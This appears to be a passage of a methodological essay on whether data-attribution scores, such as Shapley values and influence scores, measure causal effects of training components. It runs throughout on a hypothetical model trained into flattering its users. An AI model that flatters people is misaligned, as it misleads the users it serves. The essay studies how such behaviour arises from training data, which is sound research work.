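1. Developers who choose what to train on are intervening, so $v(S)$ is the outcome of an intervention.
2. A marginal contribution is the difference between two such outcomes, so it is a causal effect.
3. A Shapley value is an average of marginal contributions, and an average of causal effects is a causal quantity.

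### What follows from intervening

Training a model with A and again without it is an intervention, like giving a drug to some patients and not to others. Zhang and colleagues likewise treat a training stage as a treatment and the final model's performance as its outcome. As in any ablation, the model's makers must first define "without A".

The argument also requires that a model was actually trained on each coalition. For an untrained coalition, a datamodel only predicts what an intervention would do, and the same is true of a score reconstructed from single-source models. In-Run Data Shapley is further from an intervention on the dataset, because it evaluates coalitions at each update starting from parameters that the full dataset produced. Shares computed from such scores are causal estimates only to the extent that the scores match what retraining would give.

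Suppose the makers repeatedly draw a probability at random between 0 and 1, include B and C independently with that probability, and train the model once with A and once without it. The average difference between the two runs is A's Shapley value of 20.

So the argument is sound, but its conclusion is weak because it also applies to leave-one-out effects, add-one-in effects and Banzhaf values, which are weighted averages of marginal contributions too. A's 0, 30 and 22.5 on these measures are causal quantities, just as its Shapley value of 20 is. Each of the four is the average effect of adding A to a different mixture of pipelines, and nothing in the argument favours one mixture over another.

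The total of 60 points is also a causal effect, that of including all three components instead of none. But the argument concerns averages over many pipelines, not the division of one pipeline's score, so it doesn't imply that each Shapley value is the part of the 60 points that its component caused.

### An average over pipelines nobody would train

A's marginal contributions are 30, 0, 60 and 0, so adding or removing A does not change flattery by 20 points in any pipeline. Removing A from the pipeline the makers use does not change flattery.

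An average often matches no individual case. If a drug cures half of its patients and does nothing for the rest, no patient experiences the average effect, but doctors still find that average useful because they expect to treat more patients like those in the trial. The makers of the flattering model cannot use A's average this way, because they will never train most of the pipelines in it and the formula weights each pipeline without regard to how likely anyone is to use it.

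Sometimes there is a real population of pipelines to average over. Suppose that A is a public collection of web text and that ten companies train on it. All ten also use C, and eight have demonstrations like B. If the publisher withdraws A, flattery falls by 60 points at the two companies without B and stays the same at the other eight, for an average drop of 12. This is the causal average the publisher needs, and its weights come from counting companies. It differs from both the Shapley value of 20 and the leave-one-out effect of 0.

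### Bricks and mortar

A deeper objection is that when causes interact, there may be no fact about how much each contributed. The biologist Richard Lewontin made this case against dividing human traits between genes and environment in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974). If two men lay bricks to build a wall, we can measure their contributions by counting each man's bricks. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't work out who built more of the wall by comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. Lewontin wrote that it makes even less sense to say how much of a plant's height is due to fertiliser and how much to water.

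The Shapley value splits the 30 points that need both A and C equally between them, because symmetry requires it. The table already contains every possible experiment on these components, so no further experiment could reveal that the true split was 20 and 10.

Geneticists had tried to avoid the problem by dividing up variation instead. They asked what proportion of the differences in height across a population went with differences in genes, and what proportion with differences in environment. Lewontin objected that the answer depends on which genes and environments happen to be common in that population. The same thing happens with training components. Suppose that many companies use C, that half of them also use A, and that the use of B is independent of the use of A. The variance in their flattery scores then divides as follows:

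| Source of variance | B at 10% of companies | B at 90% of companies |
|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 5% |
| B | 9% | 47% |
| Interaction of A and B | 9% | 47% |

A's share falls from 82% to 5% only because B is more often present to make A redundant. A works in exactly the same way in both cases.

Lewontin also pointed out that removing a source of variance can increase the total. The variance in the right-hand column is 171 squared points. If every company stops using A, flattery depends entirely on whether a company has B, and the variance rises to 324 instead of falling by the 5% one might expect. The same criticism applies to a datamodel's coefficients and to any claim that a component "explains" a percentage of the variance.

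Richard Lewontin thought biologists should study the norm of reaction, a table of the trait that results from each combination of genotype and environment. Such tables are hard to obtain for people, but researchers had measured some in fruit flies. When they ranked chromosomes by how well larvae carrying them survived, the order often changed across three temperatures, so no chromosome was better by a fixed amount. The value function is the same kind of table for training, and developers can measure it when they have few components.

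Lewontin allowed an exception when effects are additive, because each cause then makes the same difference whatever else is present, and the division no longer depends on the population. He doubted the usual reasons for assuming additivity. One is that a linear model is a good first approximation, as in a Taylor series, but a Taylor series is accurate only near the point of expansion. Another is that researchers often find small interactions, but a population with a narrow range of conditions can hide large ones. A datamodel has this problem if it perfectly predicts how a model behaves after training on random halves of the data but misses the effect of deleting a whole source.

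Philosophers still disagree about whether, in general, one cause can contribute more than another. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, reports the widely accepted view that in a single case neither genes nor environment deserves particular credit for a trait, although one may be responsible for more of the variation in a population. He argues that the analysis of variance is a poor measure even of responsibility for variation. Demirtas (2022), in *Causation comes in degrees*, defends the everyday idea that one thing can be more of a cause than another, as when we ask which of two factories contributed more to a river's pollution. He acknowledges that most contemporary accounts treat causation as all or nothing.

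The factories are an easy case if their waste adds up, because then we can count tonnes as we count bricks. Even if Demirtas is right that causation comes in degrees, those degrees may not add up to the total effect, and the Shapley formula may not measure them.

### Reporting interactions beside the shares

A defender of the Shapley value can accept all of this and present the shares as a convention for dividing a total. Developers can report the interaction terms beside the shares so readers don't mistake the 20 points for the effect of deleting A.

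The flattering model's seven terms, together with the score of the empty coalition, fully determine the value function. The effect of removing A from the full pipeline is the sum of the terms for A, A with B, A with C, and all three: 30 − 30 + 30 − 30 = 0. The effect of removing both A and B is the sum of all the terms that include A or B, which is 60.

Unlike the shares, these terms require no rule for dividing anything. The term for A and C, for example, is the effect of adding A when only C is present (60) minus the effect of adding A to an empty pipeline (30). But the terms depend on the starting point. The makers could instead start with the full pipeline and record the effect of each removal beyond the effects of the smaller removals it contains.

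| Components | Adding to the empty pipeline | Removing from the full pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 0 |
| C | 0 | −30 |
| A and B | −30 | −60 |
| A and C | 30 | 0 |
| B and C | 30 | 0 |
| A, B and C | −30 | 30 |
| Total | 60 | −60 |

In the right-hand column, A and C don't interact. While B is present, removing A has no effect whether or not C is there, so the pairwise interactions don't show the amplification. Both columns are correct, and a reader can convert either into the other, but a statement such as "A and C interact strongly" is incomplete unless it specifies the pipeline.

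Whether A and C interact also depends on the scale. If A raises a score from 10 to 20, C raises it from 10 to 30, and both together raise it to 60, the interaction is 20 points on an additive scale. On a ratio scale there is no interaction, because A doubles the score, C triples it, and together they multiply it by six.

Interaction terms are also harder to measure than shares. With one run per coalition and seed noise of 10 points, a Shapley value in the flattering model has a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The term for a pair has a standard deviation of 20 points because it combines four scores at full weight, and the term for all three components combines eight, which raises it to about 28. Ten components have 1,023 terms, more than most readers would want. For a small pipeline, publishing the eight scores with their errors is simpler than publishing the terms and gives the same information.

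### Degrees of causal responsibility

Computer scientists have a different way to put a number on one cause among several. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from the idea that something can be a cause even if the outcome would have happened without it. It only has to make the difference in some altered situation, which they call a contingency. If $k$ is the smallest number of other things that must change before the outcome depends on a cause, that cause's degree of responsibility is

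$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

and anything that isn't a cause gets zero. (A further condition stops the contingency from producing the outcome's dependence by some unrelated route.) In an election won by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before one vote became decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In a vote of 6 to 5, every vote for the winner has a responsibility of 1.

The definition applies to events that either happen or don't, so we have to set a threshold for the flattering model. Suppose the behaviour counts as present when at least 50% of replies are flattering. Removing C from the full pipeline lowers the score to 30 and ends the behaviour, so C has a responsibility of 1. Removing A ends the behaviour only after one other change, the removal of B, so A has a responsibility of 1/2, and so does B.

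| Method, with presence at 50% or more | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |

Responsibilities don't have to add up to a fixed total, so they can't divide a payment. But they show the roles of A and B, which leave-one-out misses, and they are easy to interpret. A responsibility of 1/2 for A means that one other component would have to change before A became decisive.

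Responsibility is very sensitive to the threshold at which the behaviour counts as present. If the threshold is 20%, the full model still flatters without C, and C makes no difference under any contingency. C's responsibility then drops from 1 to 0, while A and B keep 1/2 each.

The definition can also reflect what happened during training, which the value function alone cannot. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Either throw would have broken it, but Suzy's rock arrives first. In a causal model that records only who threw, both are causes. Adding a record of whose rock hit the bottle leaves Suzy as the only cause, with a responsibility of 1/2.

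The pretraining documents in A may be like Suzy's rock. If they taught the model to flatter before it saw the demonstrations in B, there may have been nothing left for B to teach. If the causal model includes that detail, B's responsibility falls to 0 and A's stays at 1/2, provided that we exclude odd contingencies in which B is the only source of flattery and still teaches nothing. The makers can't tell from the eight final scores whether this happened. They would have to look at checkpoints from before and after each component.

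Chockler and Halpern note that one may want to exclude such unreasonable contingencies in general. This resembles the objection to coalitions nobody would train. If nobody could build a working assistant without demonstrations, "without B" is not an allowed contingency, and A is no longer a cause.

Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of blame as the average responsibility across the situations that person considered possible beforehand, weighted by their likelihood. Suppose the supplier of A knows that the makers will use C but thinks B has an even chance of being in the pipeline. A's responsibility would be 1/2 with B and 1 without it, so the supplier's degree of blame is 3/4. Chockler and Halpern say that neither their definition of responsibility nor that of blame covers moral responsibility, which also depends on a person's intentions and available alternatives.

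A later review, *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014), adds normality to the definition of a cause, because what is normal or typical affects what people call a cause. If every assistant learns from warm demonstrations but few learn from scraped gushing reviews, many people would name the reviews as the cause, although A and B are interchangeable in the value function.

Zhang and colleagues doubt that these definitions work for the training of large models, because they suit small problems whose outcomes can be listed. The objection holds when the components are single updates or documents. But three components give only eight outcomes, and the calculation takes a few minutes once the models exist.

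### Which property of a component acts

Even an accurate effect for A shows only that the documents mattered, not which of their properties did. The gushing reviews are full of praise, short, informal, addressed to the reader and mostly about products, and any of these properties might have produced the flattery. If the makers don't know which one did, they may delete the reviews and then collect new documents with the same property.

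They can find out by editing one property and keeping the others. For instance, they could have a language model rewrite every review with the same topic, length and tone of address but a lukewarm verdict. Rewriting changes other things too, such as vocabulary and spelling, so they also need a control in which the same language model paraphrases the reviews and keeps the praise. Suppose they test this in a pipeline with C but without B:

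| Version of A | Flattering replies (%) |
|---|---|
| Original reviews | 60 |
| Paraphrased, praise kept | 57 |
| Paraphrased, verdict lukewarm | 15 |

Rewriting itself accounts for 3 points and the praise for 42. The remaining 15 come from something the edit left in place. If the makers had run the same test with B in the pipeline, the result would have been 60 in all three rows, because B is enough without any version of A. A test of a property therefore also has to remove or edit the substitutes.

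Blank and colleagues made an edit of this kind when they kept OLMo 3's prompts and preferred replies but changed which model wrote the rejected ones. In a simpler case, Ilyas and colleagues found that for half of their CIFAR-10 test images, changing the labels of 35 well-chosen training images was enough to make a classifier misclassify the test image. The pictures were unchanged, so the labels must have been responsible. When they removed training images instead, it took nearly 200. The two numbers measure different things, because a false label pushes the classifier towards the wrong class, while removing an image only takes away a push towards the right one.

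Another approach is to build new data that have only the suspected property. Chen and colleagues had a language model describe the patterns in the pretraining examples that most influenced induction heads, then write code to generate new text with those patterns. Text generated from the smallest model's patterns made the heads form sooner in the larger models too. Because this text has none of the original sources or subject matter, the result is good evidence that the repetitive structure itself has an effect. Other properties may also matter, since real examples matched for repetition worked less well than the selected ones.

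Chen and colleagues' design gives less support to their further claim that the induction heads underlie in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. The data that sped up the heads also improved in-context learning, and holding back the heads reduced it, which they call direct causal evidence. But they intervened on the data, and the same data could have improved both separately. To test whether one depends on the other, they would need to change the heads while leaving the data alone.

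### Comparing released models

Comparing models that companies have already released would be much cheaper, but it can lead someone to credit the wrong part of the training. Suppose that one company's model was trained on A, B and C and flatters in 60% of its replies, while another's was trained on B alone and flatters in 30%. C produced the whole difference of 30 points, since adding A to B and C changes nothing. But someone who notices that only the first company used gushing reviews might credit A with the difference.

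Adding more models helps only if they combine the components differently. If five companies use both A and C and five use neither, the scores fit equally well whether A or C is responsible. Real models also differ in size, architecture, training length and many data sources that companies don't disclose, and companies tend to make certain choices together. Comparing models shows which components and behaviours occur together, which is a reasonable way to find possible causes, but it can't measure a component's effect.

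Comparing a model before and after a training stage is safer, because the two versions share everything up to that point. The comparison identifies the combined effect of the stage's data, objective and extra updates. OpenAI's GPT-4o update included several changes in one release, so comparing the old and new versions could reveal only their joint effect.

### Estimating an effect from one run's checkpoints

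Under stronger assumptions, researchers can sometimes estimate an effect without intervening. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) does this for memorisation, which it defines as the effect that training on a text has on the model's ability to predict it. The estimate depends on how well the model would have predicted the text without training on it, which researchers cannot observe for a text in the training set.

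A simple estimate compares a batch of training texts with held-out texts. This works if texts were assigned to the training set at random. It can fail if, for example, developers removed duplicates from the training set but not from the held-out set.

Lesci and colleagues therefore borrow a design from economics called difference-in-differences. If the model trains on batch $g$ at step $g$, the estimated effect at a later checkpoint $c$ is

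$$\big[\bar Y_c(g) - \bar Y_{g-1}(g)\big] - \big[\bar Y_c(\text{held out}) - \bar Y_{g-1}(\text{held out})\big]$$

where $\bar Y$ is the average log-probability that the model gives to a group of texts. Suppose a batch goes from −100 just before the model trains on it to −92 at checkpoint $c$, while the held-out texts go from −104 to −99. The batch improved by 8 and the held-out texts by 5, so memorisation accounts for 3. Comparing only the final values would have given 7, because the batch was easier to begin with.

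The design rests on two assumptions:

- Parallel trends: without training on the batch, the model's predictions of it would have improved by as much, on average, as its predictions of the held-out texts.
- No anticipation: training on the batch has no effect before it happens.

The first assumption is weaker than random assignment, since the model's performance on texts from the same source would follow the same trend anyway. It could still fail if developers picked a batch because the model was doing unusually badly on it, as the model might have improved faster on those texts than on others even without training on them. The second assumption is safe in ordinary training.

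Lesci and colleagues applied this to the Pythia models. Larger models memorised more strongly and for longer, and memorisation also depended considerably on the learning rate and on a batch's position in training. The patterns were similar enough across sizes to predict a large model's memorisation from a small one's. The estimates require no retraining and describe the particular trained model, but they are averages over a batch and don't give the effect of a single text.

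Flattery is harder to study this way. The makers can compare texts the model trained on with texts it didn't, but A could have affected any of the model's replies, so there is no unaffected group to compare against. If A contained only film reviews, the makers might compare flattery about film essays with flattery about other essays. But any habit that spread from films to other subjects would raise flattery in both groups, and the estimate of A's effect would be too low.

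One could instead compare two companies over time. Suppose one adds A between versions and its score rises from 30 to 60, while the other doesn't add A and its score rises from 20 to 35. A's estimated effect is then 15 points, assuming the first company's score would also have risen by 15 without A. That assumption is hard to believe when every new version changes dozens of other things.

### Single-run scores as predictions

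Scores from influence functions, MAGIC and similar methods may predict what an intervention would do. Chen and colleagues write that influence scores "do not inherently imply causality", so they retrained their small models without the selected examples. Retraining OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters would have taken too much compute, so for those they only inspected the top-ranked examples. These looked plausible and showed clear linguistic patterns, but many methods of ranking text would probably turn up plausible examples, so the causal claim remains untested at those sizes.

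A more recent method shows how much can stand between a score and an effect. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, studied why a 3-billion-parameter Llama model refuses some requests. They worked in three steps:

1. They fitted a linear model that predicts the tendency to refuse from 75 features of the model's internal activations.
2. For each of 200 fine-tuning examples, they simulated a single update and measured how it changed the linear model's coefficients.
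3. They flagged examples whose main effect was on features they weren't meant to change, and retrained without them.

Retraining without the flagged examples improved accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points over training on the full training set. This is the evidence that matters for whether the shares identify causes, but its strength depends on how far the gain exceeds that from removing the same number of examples at random. The 4.5-point gain is also the best result rather than a typical one.

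The scores alone would be much weaker evidence. The linear model was correct on 67% of a set of harmful requests, compared with 63% for always giving the more common answer. Its advantage was larger on a balanced set, where it was correct on 64%, compared with 50%. Habibi and colleagues therefore treat it as a rough guide to the model's decisions. They decided against dividing each score by the size of the example's gradient, partly because doing so reversed the order they expected between harmful and harmless examples. This may have been the right choice, but it means the expected order can't be used to test the method.

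Gradient size also undermined the scores in Nautiyal's experiment, where a ranking that ignored the behaviour did about as well as those that targeted it. Retraining without the top-ranked replies could also have misled him if he had compared the retrained model only with the one from the full pipeline. Removing the updates in which a model learns the most will probably weaken many behaviours, so a fair control removes other examples with equally large gradients.

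### A design that identifies effects

For the flattering model, the makers can train all eight coalitions with five seeds each, or 40 runs. This is a fully crossed design, in which each component appears both with and without every combination of the others. They replace each absent component with the same amount of neutral material: ordinary web text for A, plain demonstrations for B, and preference pairs without a flattering side for C. Differences between the coalitions then reflect what the components contain rather than how long the model trained.

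If the neutral material teaches no flattery and the seed noise is 10 points, the true values and standard errors are as follows:

| Quantity | True value | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing A from the full pipeline | 0 | 6.3 |
| Shapley value of A | 20 | 3.3 |
| Interaction of A and C | 30 | 8.9 |
| Interaction of all three | −30 | 12.6 |

Forty runs are enough to detect the interaction of A and C, but the three-way term is still uncertain. Reducing its standard error to 5 points would take 32 seeds per coalition, or 256 runs.

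With 20 components, the makers can't train every combination, so they decide by coin flip whether each component goes into each run. This removes the correlation between A and the other components that makes released models so hard to compare. If the scores have a standard deviation of 25 points across 200 such runs, the average effect of each component has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the interaction between each pair has one of about 7. These effects are averages over random pipelines, so the makers still have to train the pipeline in use without A to learn what deleting A from it does.

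The experimenter should also randomize the order of the runs and which machine each one uses. If all the runs with A take place before a software update and all the runs without it take place after, the update's effect could be mistaken for A's. The people or models that grade the replies shouldn't be told which coalition produced them.

To separate the effect of the reviews' praise from that of their other properties, the makers can add the paraphrased and lukewarm versions of A to the pipeline with C and without B. With five seeds for each version, this takes ten more runs. To test a single-run method, they can record its ranking before retraining, then compare separate runs that remove the top-ranked examples, the same number of random examples, and the same number of examples with similar gradient sizes.

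Researchers should first write down the list of components, the behaviour score, the comparisons they care about and the results they expect. A useful prediction is specific enough to fail, such as "removing A changes the score by less than 10 points, and removing A and B together lowers it by at least 40". "A matters" is too vague because it would fit almost any outcome.

Nautiyal's study illustrates how setting a standard in advance can prevent a premature claim. He had decided that the direction of a gradient would count as identifying the responsible replies only if it beat both chance and gradient size, with a confidence interval no wider than 0.15. No seed met the standard. On seed 1 the direction beat both, but its interval was 0.152 wide, so he recorded the result as inconclusive. His repeat with new replies supported that caution.

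He also recommends checking beforehand that a perfect method could beat chance by a detectable margin. Among the steps in which his model learned anything, a perfect step-by-step ranking could have beaten chance by only about 0.11, so a test there had little power to tell a good method from a useless one. He also compared each run's length with its settings and found a run that had silently resumed from an interrupted attempt, mixing the checkpoints of two different trainings, so he excluded it.
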